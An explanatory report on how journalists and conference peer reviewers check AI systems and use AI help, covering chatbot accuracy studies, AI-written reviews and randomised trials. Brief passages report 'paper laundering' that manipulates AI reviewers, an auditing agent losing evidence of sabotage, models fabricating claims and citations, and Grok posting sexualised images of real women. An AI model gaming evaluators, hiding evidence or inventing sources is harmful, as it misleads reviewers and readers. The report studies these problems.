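Journalists look for faults that AI companies miss. They rarely have access to a model's training data or internal activity, so they mostly ask it questions, collect its outputs or request documents from organisations that use it.

Newsrooms judge AI products, make journalism with AI and correct it, and use AI tools to investigate AI systems. Only the last fully qualifies as human-AI scrutiny of AI. Journalists who judge a chatbot's answers by hand work without an AI helper. Correcting AI drafts comes closer, because a person has to spot what is wrong with a model's output, but the aim is to publish a story. No one in these projects compared a human-AI team with people working alone on the same material, so the projects provide no evidence that a team finds more faults.

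### Journalists who judge chatbots

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led one of the largest tests of how chatbots handle news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

The researchers chose 30 questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the chatbots to use its reporting where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their websites, so they lifted the blocks for the test.

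Journalists then rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They checked accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the chatbot had added a point of view that its source did not express. They marked each of these as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or said they didn't know. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

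Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. (Some broadcasters added local questions, which bring the total to over 3,000 answers but aren't included in these figures.) Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers. A correct answer that cited no source could count among these, so the 45% is not a rate of factual errors. Significant accuracy issues affected 20% of answers. Gemini had at least one significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for the other three chatbots.

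Raters may need background knowledge to catch some errors in AI answers. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as if it were news. It also altered the quotation and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. Anyone who opened the link could have seen that the video was unrelated, but the satire was easier to recognise for someone who knew the programme.

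People did all the judging, so the study is a baseline that a human-AI team would have to improve on. The baseline is incomplete because nobody knows how many faults the journalists missed. Staff at each broadcaster checked that every significant issue had clear evidence, and the central team then checked the data again. These checks remove false alarms but do less to find faults that a journalist overlooked. The published method doesn't mention a second journalist independently rating the same answers.

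A newsroom could find some of the faults its journalists missed by running an AI critic on the answers they had approved, then having a journalist check what it flagged. OpenAI did much the same with the ChatGPT training answers that its raters had called "flawless".

### The need for repeated tests

The study used 271 journalists to rate about 3,000 answers, or roughly 11 each. By the time the report came out in October 2025, ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Chatbots can change a lot between tests. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs intensive human work at every stage, and they want future evaluations to be faster, more frequent and larger.

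EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it and the BBC do not appear to have published a repeat in 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish readership research organisation presented its own replication in January, with similar results. In August, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

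The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a series of tests that can also catch chatbots changing their answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some chatbots gave outdated information as current or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, their answers were clearly inconsistent over time, which a single round of questions can't reveal. Annotating repeated answers takes even more human time than annotating a single round, so AI help would be most useful for this kind of test.

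### Handing the judging to AI

Forum AI, a company whose founders include several former journalists, uses people to set the standard and AI to apply it. *Introducing NewsBench* describes how former Cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts defined a good answer to a news question. The company then adjusted its AI judges until they matched the experts' consensus 86% of the time. The judges scored 12,542 answers from four chatbots, about four times as many as the EBU's journalists scored. They found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers, and the rate ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok.

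Even with 86% agreement, the AI judges could have given many wrong verdicts. If they had wrongly found an error in 14% of sound answers, they would have reported errors in at least 14% of every chatbot's answers. They reported errors in only 9% of ChatGPT's, which suggests that they raise false alarms about facts in fewer than 14% of sound answers, but they could still miss many real errors. Forum AI's announcement gives only the overall agreement rate, not how often a single expert agreed with the consensus, so we can't tell whether the AI judges are better or worse than one expert working alone.

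Another way to test thousands of answers is to ask questions whose answers are already known. The New York Times had the AI start-up Oumi test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, in this way. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions. According to the Times article, as reprinted by the Miami Herald, 85% of the results were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

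Oumi also checked whether the linked websites supported the answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by those websites rose from 37% to 56%. The summaries had become more accurate but harder for a reader to verify, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

Google called the method flawed and pointed to problems in SimpleQA, according to Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*. Such problems matter more as chatbots improve. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, those mistakes could account for up to a third of the errors recorded in February.

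AI can also write the questions. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes how the British think tank IPPR had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 100 news queries for a study of which news outlets chatbots cite. This saves work, but a model's queries may differ from those readers type, which is why the EBU started from real searches.

### An editor who caught what students had accepted

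*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) reports a 14-week study of a student newsroom. Five journalism students turned web articles into short TikTok videos, usually by acting out a conversation between two characters. A tool built on GPT-4 suggested characters and drafted scripts, which the students could accept, edit or regenerate. One of the researchers, acting as editor, reviewed each video and decided whether to publish it.

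The editor recorded the problems in the first version of each of the 26 videos. She called a problem major if the student had to reshoot the whole video, and minor if only part of it. She traced 11 of the 15 major problems and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI.

The students had accepted flawed suggestions from the tool, even though they had to speak the lines on camera. The most common major problem was a tone so positive that the news sounded like an advertisement. Minor problems included phrases such as "a little bird told me", which is not an acceptable way to attribute information in a news report. When the researchers asked why they had kept such phrases, students typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool in a separate study also accepted flawed suggestions.

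The AI caused 76% of the problems (26 of 34), but the students had used it for 77% of the videos (20 of 26), so the count doesn't show that the AI made more mistakes than the students would have made without it. One student wrote three scripts without the AI, and all three contained too little information to publish.

The newsroom caught the AI's most inappropriate suggestions before filming. For a story about support for expectant mothers, the tool proposed that the students play pregnant Black women. The students felt they could not do this respectfully, so they changed the characters to concerned relatives. Failures of this kind affected three of the 26 videos. The students let through less glaring faults. Wang and colleagues think the students deferred to the AI because they were trained in journalism but not in making this kind of video. People in the over-reliance experiments similarly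 missed errors they lacked the knowledge to recognise.

The students' work improved with the editor's feedback. All five had to reshoot their first video completely, but their later videos more often needed small changes or none. The editor noticed that the students had begun to anticipate what the tool would suggest. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study, who got no feedback, did not become more careful after seeing the AI make mistakes.

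The editor had not written the scripts, and her job was to find fault with them. She was also more experienced than the students, so the study can't show which of these advantages mattered most. Because she alone decided what counted as a problem, nobody knows what she missed. The newsroom had no AI critic. One that flagged promotional language might have saved the students some reshoots, or they might have deferred to that AI as well.

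### Checking what an AI finds in documents

Investigative reporters can use AI to search large collections of documents, but they must then check that it hasn't invented anything. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) describes a search system that runs on an ordinary laptop, so confidential files never have to leave the newsroom. A small language model summarises the collection, plans several searches and writes a report on each. The model then scores the reports for relevance and coverage, and merges those that pass into a briefing. Each claim has a code that leads to the passage it came from.

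The researchers tested three models on 64 documents about the environmental impact of AI and 292 about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen. They split the search reports into claims and checked whether the cited passages supported them. They gave each invented claim one to three points for severity and averaged the points per report.

| Model | Documents | Claims supported | Severity points per report |
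|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | AI and environment | 95% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Golf course | 98% | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AI and environment | 92% | 22.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Golf course | 100% | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI and environment | 100% | 8.6 |

GPT-OSS did well on the Scottish golf course dispute but very badly on the environmental impact of AI, where its 22.5 points mean that an average report contained between 7 and 23 inventions. A newsroom that had tested the model only on the golf course would have trusted it too much. The model often referred to documents and facts that it had not found in its search. Hagar and colleagues suspect that it remembered them from its training, which probably covered AI's environmental impact much better than a Scottish planning dispute.

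The support rate could also mislead an editor. Gemma's was 100%, yet its reports still contained made-up material, so the support rate and the measure of invention evidently didn't cover the same claims.

The system's own quality check did not score whether a report was true, so it could not be expected to catch such errors. Mistakes in the search reports passed into the final briefing unchanged. Even Qwen, the most reliable model, added two severe fabrications and an invalid citation when it merged its reports on the golf course. A reporter who had carefully checked each search report would therefore still have to check the briefing.

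The codes make this easier, because a reporter can go straight to the passage, but they don't help with documents the search never found. The researchers noticed that the system concentrated on the golf course's building plans and permits and missed other potentially valuable material, but they did not measure how much. They measured how often the models erred, but they did not test reporters, either alone or with the system, so the study doesn't show how often a journalist would have noticed the errors.

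### Investigating AI with AI

Clear examples of reporters using AI to investigate AI are hard to find. Pulitzer Center's *Reporting On (and With) Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a collection of methods from journalists the centre has funded, lists investigations of AI separately from investigations that use machine learning. In most of the ten machine-learning projects, reporters looked for things such as illegal airstrips, gold mines, corporate landlords and abandoned oil wells. The project closest to scrutinising a technology platform came from Documented, a newsroom that serves immigrant communities. It used machine learning to find trends in thousands of TikTok videos, but to study misinformation in them, not to examine an AI system.

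Reporters have investigated algorithms successfully without help from AI. The *AI Accountability Reporting Guide*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network and the Pulitzer Center, gives several examples. Reporters at El Confidencial obtained the formula that the Catalan prison system used to predict reoffending, and found that it gave some groups higher scores because of irrelevant or discriminatory factors. Rest of World analysed 3,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney and found crude national stereotypes. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism collected thousands of fare quotes from the ride-hailing app Grab and found that it always charged its heavy-traffic fee. The guide doesn't describe AI tools helping with any of these investigations. An AI might have sorted the pictures faster, but it would have added little to the comparison of fares.

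*AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), a research review from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, says that journalists can use AI tools to test opaque systems on a large scale. Its example is a Lighthouse Reports investigation into AI that Spain's social security agency uses in decisions about sick leave. But the review's summary of the investigation doesn't mention any AI tool that the reporters used, so the example is weak support for the claim. The review also warns that opaque AI tools can make evidence harder to trace, and that every investigation is different, which limits the savings from building a tool.

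The clearest example concerns Grok, a chatbot that posts images on the social network X. In early 2026, Grok posted large numbers of sexualised pictures, many of them altered photographs of real women. For *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, New York Times reporters used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January. One model identified images containing women, and the other judged whether images were sexual. Reporters then checked the models' labels on a selection of the posts. The article's description of this method gives no error rate.

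The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 images, which it also analysed with AI help. It counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, which corresponds to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Times conservatively estimated 1.8 million over nine days. The two figures don't confirm or contradict each other, because they cover different periods and the Times counted only images of women, while the campaign group also counted images of men and children.

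With a sample of 20,000, chance alone would move the campaign group's estimate by only about 30,000 images in either direction. If the AI's labelling errors raised or lowered the share of sexualised images by two percentage points, the estimate would be off by about 92,000. The accuracy of the labels therefore matters more than the size of the sample.

To measure that accuracy, reporters need to check random images from both sides of the AI's decision. Suppose the models flag 200,000 of 525,000 images. Reporters check some by hand and find that 90% of the flagged images are sexualised, as are 5% of the unflagged ones. The corrected total is

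0.90 × 200,000 + 0.05 × 325,000 = 196,250

If they had checked only flagged images, they would have arrived at 180,000 and missed more than 16,000. (These figures are invented.)

People could have estimated the overall share without AI. Someone who spent five seconds on each of 2,000 random images would finish in under three hours and know the share to within about two percentage points. AI is more useful for finding rare cases. heise online's *Analyses* reports that the campaign group's estimate included more than 23,000 images of children. That is about 0.5% of the total, so a sample of 2,000 would contain only about ten. A model can search every image and pass the suspicious ones to a person, although the result depends on how many it misses.

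### Why newsrooms struggle to write their own tests

Before relying on AI for this kind of work, a newsroom needs to know how well the AI handles the newsroom's own material. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a day-long workshop where 23 journalism practitioners, including reporters, engineers, managers and academics, discussed how to design tests of this. The researchers invited people with experience of generative AI, so newsrooms with less experience may face greater obstacles.

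Participants found it hard to turn their judgement into a score that applied to more than one story. A summary for readers might need to be engaging, for example, while one for a reporter's own use needs to be unbiased and name its sources. Many relied on what they called "vibe-based" evaluation, which meant trying a model on the task and seeing whether the result felt right.

Journalistic values were no easier to measure. Some participants would accept lower accuracy from an internal tool than from one that readers use. They also saw conflicts between values, since publishing faster leaves less time for a person to check the result.

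Test data was a further problem. A newsroom's own files make the most realistic test, but they are often private. Published material is easier to share, but a model may already have been trained on the answers. Participants also disagreed about whether editors, lawyers or the audience should decide which answers are right. Their organisations had little time or staff for any of this work.

Some participants wanted a shared benchmark for journalism, partly to pressure AI developers. Many preferred a "cookbook" that would help each newsroom build its own tests. Li and colleagues made a prototype with three documents that combine explanations with code. Each document tests how well models extract information from the data behind a published investigation, such as MuckRock's report on how US agencies answered requests about their use of AI. Journalists can change the prompt, choose other models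 and see roughly what a test will cost.

The prototype covers a task with fairly clear right answers and leaves harder questions, such as fairness, for later. Its data come from stories published between 2019 and 2025, so models may have been trained on some of the answers. It also scores the AI alone, so a newsroom that used it would learn how often a model is wrong but not how often its reporters would notice. Kulveit and colleagues criticise this gap in AI testing generally.

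### Work arranged around the machine

Even when a tool is accurate, newsrooms can give people the wrong tasks. Online Journalism Blog's *Many newsrooms are not optimised for what humans do best* quotes Agnes Stenbom Swedling, who criticises newsrooms for "machine-centric hybridisation". On this view, newsrooms design workflows around what machines do well, such as working fast and recognising patterns, and then fit people's tasks around the machines. This arrangement is hard to reverse once it is part of a newsroom's infrastructure. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person in this position a "reverse centaur", someone conscripted to assist a machine.

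This is a problem for scrutiny as well as job satisfaction. A journalist who checks machine output all day is in much the same position as the Claude Code users who approved nearly every request. Such a journalist may also get less practice at reporting, and so gain less of the knowledge that let Radio France's journalist recognise a joke.

In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) review 209 publications and other records and describe journalists gradually deferring to language models on editorial questions without anyone having decided that they should. They attribute this partly to automation bias and partly to the models being built into everyday tools. They think involving journalists in designing those tools might help, but newsrooms may consult journalists only for show. The review interprets existing work and does not measure how often journalists defer or how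 many faults get through as a result.

Paul Bradshaw, who teaches data journalism at Birmingham City University and wrote the blog post, replies that newsrooms can avoid this outcome. Journalists have to make their judgements explicit when they instruct an AI, he says, and if it takes over routine work, they have more time to choose and check stories. He cites a Toronto Star investigation of Ontario mayors' powers, in which reporters set out their editorial criteria before a custom AI tool applied them to thousands of documents.

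Reporters could examine a chatbot's answers in the same way, and Forum AI's judges already work much like this. But a tool that applies fixed criteria may miss a problem that nobody thought to include. The EBU's journalists could describe problems in their own words as well as rate them. In describing the Toronto Star project, Bradshaw doesn't say how often the tool misapplied the criteria, or whether reporters read any of the documents it passed over.

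## AI reviewers alongside human reviewers of research

Researchers present many claims about AI systems at AI conferences, such as that a training method makes a model safer. Other researchers review each paper before the conference accepts it, so they are often the first outsiders to check such a claim. They may notice an unfair comparison or a mistake in a proof, but they seldom test the system itself, so they are unlikely to find a failure that the paper's experiments didn't cover.

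Conferences are struggling to find enough reviewers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Several conferences have therefore tried using AI to review papers or to improve the reviews that people write.

It is hard to tell whether this help works, because nobody knows the correct assessment of a new paper. Conference decisions are a poor substitute. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, cite this as a reason to judge AI reviewers by their individual criticisms instead of their verdicts.

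### An AI review for every paper

AAAI gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its 2026 main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them. The model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, experiments, technical correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper and revised it. All the reviews together took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

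Another model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or missing sections, and the organisers read the reviews it flagged. The screening model had no access to the papers, so it could not check whether a criticism was correct.

Authors and reviewers saw the clearly labelled AI review next to at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. Senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers went on to a second round, where authors could reply to it.

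To measure what the system catches, Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plant errors, one at a time, in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, which produced 783 faulty versions. They compared the full system with a single request to review the paper.

| Kind of planted error | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
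| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The staged system found many more errors than the single request but still missed over a third. It also left some errors it had found out of the final review. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the errors of that kind, but the final review included only 45%. Anthropic's auditing agent similarly lost evidence of sabotage when it summarised its conversations. The test had no human reviewers and did not count false alarms, so it can't show how the system compares with human reviewers or how much it would help them.

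### What people preferred and what was correct

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. They rated how much they agreed with statements about a review, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. They scored 0.67 points higher on accurately identifying technical errors, 0.61 higher on raising points the respondent had not considered, and 0.48 higher on thoroughness. But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

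In written comments, people most often praised the AI's concrete advice on revising a paper. The most common complaint was that it judged novelty and significance poorly. Others found the reviews too long, or noticed that the AI had misread the paper or knew too little about the field.

These ratings measure opinion, so a respondent could credit a review with finding technical errors without anyone confirming that the errors were real. Responding was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews came from an AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because human reviews came with scores that could get a paper rejected.

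Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI had changed their view of the paper. Because every paper got an AI review, the pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether committees found more faults or made better decisions with the AI's help.

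### Randomised trials of AI help

In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tested AI feedback on reviews for its 2025 conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for the feedback and used the rest as a comparison group. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system sent suggestions privately to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

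In a trial by Thakkar and colleagues, reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases. However, the team had picked these cases from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted fewer than one suggestion in five.

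Authors wrote 6% longer replies when their reviewer had been selected for feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

The ICLR trial shows that AI can get reviewers to explain themselves better, but not that it helps them find more faults. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to avoid suggesting new criticisms. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the system's purpose as improving the discussion between authors and reviewers, not arguing for or against a paper. The system also rarely pointed out reviewers' misunderstandings, because it could do so only when it was certain of the mistake and could quote the passage that proved it.

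A tool that did challenge reviewers' criticisms might meet more resistance. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had taken part. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that questioned their judgement of the paper under review.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran another randomised experiment in 2026, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). It assigned 1,008 reviewers to a policy that banned language models and 912 to one that allowed limited use. All of them had agreed to work under either policy. The researchers could compare reviews written under both policies for 940 papers. Allowing language models made reviews 5.5 to 7% longer but had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or decisions.

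None of these measures counts the real flaws each group found, so the experiment can't show whether language models help reviewers catch more of them. It also tests the policies more directly than the models, because some reviewers may not use a model where it is allowed and others may use one despite a ban. Suppose 50% of reviewers used a model where it was allowed and 30% used one despite the ban. Even if using a model raised a paper's score by one point, the groups' average scores would differ by only 0.2 points. The researchers ran some of the reviews through a detector of AI-written text to see how much each group used AI.

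### How often AI criticisms are right

Kim and colleagues had 45 expert scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences and were not mainly about AI, so the results may not carry over fully to AI conferences.

The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews, and the AI criticisms from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the manuscript, its supplementary files and any submitted code, and search the web. Each model could make up to five criticisms per paper. The experts judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was important, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

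| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated person | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated person | 79% | 36% |

The top-rated human reviewers made fewer mistakes than any of the AIs, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests. The other two AIs also had larger shares than these reviewers, but those differences could be due to chance. Human reviewers wrote longer lists that included small remarks, and in total the top-rated ones made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did.

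The experts' judgements were not perfectly reliable either. When two experts assessed the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how important it was. Much of the agreement on correctness would have occurred by chance, because most criticisms were correct.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms (26%) did not appear in any human review of the same paper. Of these, 81.8% were correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that people had also made, a difference that could be due to chance. The criticisms made only by AI were somewhat less likely to be highly important.

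### One AI reviewer or three

A second reviewer is useful only for what the first one missed, so Kim and colleagues also measured how much reviewers repeat each other. They paired every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another, and counted a match if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. They used a model to do the matching and corrected for its error rate. Criticisms matched in 3.4% of pairs from two humans, 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI, and 20.9% of pairs from two different AIs.

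These percentages look small because they are shares of all possible pairs of points. If two reviewers make the same five points, only 5 of the 25 possible pairs match, which is 20%. The AIs made at most five points each, so 20.9% means that they repeated each other heavily. The other figures are lower partly because people made longer lists. Overlap can also be measured as the share of one person's criticisms that a second reviewer also made, which was about 26% if the second reviewer was a person and 27% if it was an AI.

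Kim and colleagues then used 53 of the papers to estimate what different panels of three reviewers would produce. The table shows averages per paper, calculated from the published counts. "Useful" means correct, important and well supported.

| Panel | All criticisms | Useful | Useful and made by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| Two people, one AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
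| One person, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Kim and colleagues recommend the panel of two people and one AI because it matches three people in the number of useful points made by only one reviewer, and there is less to read. But that count excludes useful points made by more than one reviewer. If each shared point came from exactly two reviewers, three people would raise about 7.5 different useful points per paper, two people and an AI 6.9, and three AIs 4.7. On this rough estimate, replacing one person with an AI loses less than a tenth of the useful points, while replacing all three loses more than a third. The limit of five criticisms per AI accounts for some of the loss.

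AAAI added an AI reviewer without removing anyone, which the table does not cover. The other figures give a rough idea of the benefit. An AI made about 4.2 criticisms per paper, of which 26% were new and 48% of the new ones were useful:

4.2 × 0.26 × 0.48 ≈ 0.5

An added AI reviewer would contribute about one new useful criticism for every two papers. A longer AI review might contribute more, but people would also have more to read. This estimate comes from pooling reviews that people and AIs wrote separately, so it doesn't show what happens when a person reads the AI's review before writing their own.

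### People and AI checking each other

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that a reviewer who finds a flaw should not be the only one to decide how much it counts against the paper. They propose "mutual supervision", in which people rate a paper with the help of an AI's critique, and an AI checks critiques written by people.

In a test on a single paper, ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique without a score, and four newly recruited people used it to rate the paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. ICLR had rejected the paper in 2025 after its own reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. All four recruits found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought the critique improved the quality of their work. Their scores may be close only because the same critique anchored them. Two of them never looked at the paper, so they could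 not have noticed anything the critique left out.

The AI also read the four original reviews with the scores removed and inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the text. One reviewer had given a 3, but their review apparently read more like a 6, and the AI also flagged it as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. A mismatch like this could prompt the person making the final decision to look more closely. But the AI flagged all four human reviews, and no one independently checked whether its flags were right. When the researchers had the AI rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8 and flagged nothing.

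An experienced conference official considered all this material and rejected the paper, as ICLR had. The trial covered only one paper and had no comparison group, so it shows that people can carry out the procedure but not whether it finds more faults or leads to better decisions. Wang and colleagues also describe it only as a test of feasibility.

### Manipulation, length and judgement

Authors can tailor a paper to an AI reviewer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which a model receives a paper and an AI review of it, then rewrites the text to raise its AI score without improving the science. AAAI's reviews had no scores to inflate, and the organisers kept their prompts secret to make manipulation harder. But a laundered paper might still attract fewer criticisms and so mislead committee members who take a short list of problems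 as a good sign.

The same paper reports that AI scores agree much more with each other (a correlation of 0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Human scores also predicted acceptance better. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted one would have the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison favours human reviewers because committees see their scores when deciding. It is better evidence against letting AIs score papers than against using them to look for errors.

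Biswas and colleagues think a length limit would easily fix the complaint about long reviews, but shortening a review can remove good points. Kim and colleagues had another AI filter the criticisms. For panels of two people and one AI, the filter cut the criticisms that were not useful from 11.5 to 4.7 per paper, but also cut the useful ones from 9.9 to 6.3.

Poor judgement of what matters may be harder to fix. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study most often faulted the AIs for not knowing what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce its analysis, although physicists at CERN usually keep such material internal. Yet the same experts rated the AIs' correct criticisms as more important, on average, than those of the best human reviewers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AAAI survey,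 because the limit of five criticisms may have made the AIs give only their strongest, and recognising a serious flaw is a different task from judging how new or significant a whole paper is.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that AI should look for errors and people should decide how much they matter. Their test for such tools uses 1,164 contradictions planted in AI conference papers. Review systems caught more of the contradictions close to a paper's main claims than of those in minor details. Real errors may be harder to catch, since people who checked 50 of the planted contradictions found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. Teo and colleagues also found that AI review systems can still be manipulated.

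AI reviewers can also do checks that people rarely have time for. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 compared a formula in a paper on neural networks for physics with the submitted code, and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the researchers had used. The expert who assessed this criticism was impressed and admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes too long. When a paper is about an AI system, the code may be the closest a reviewer gets to the system itself.
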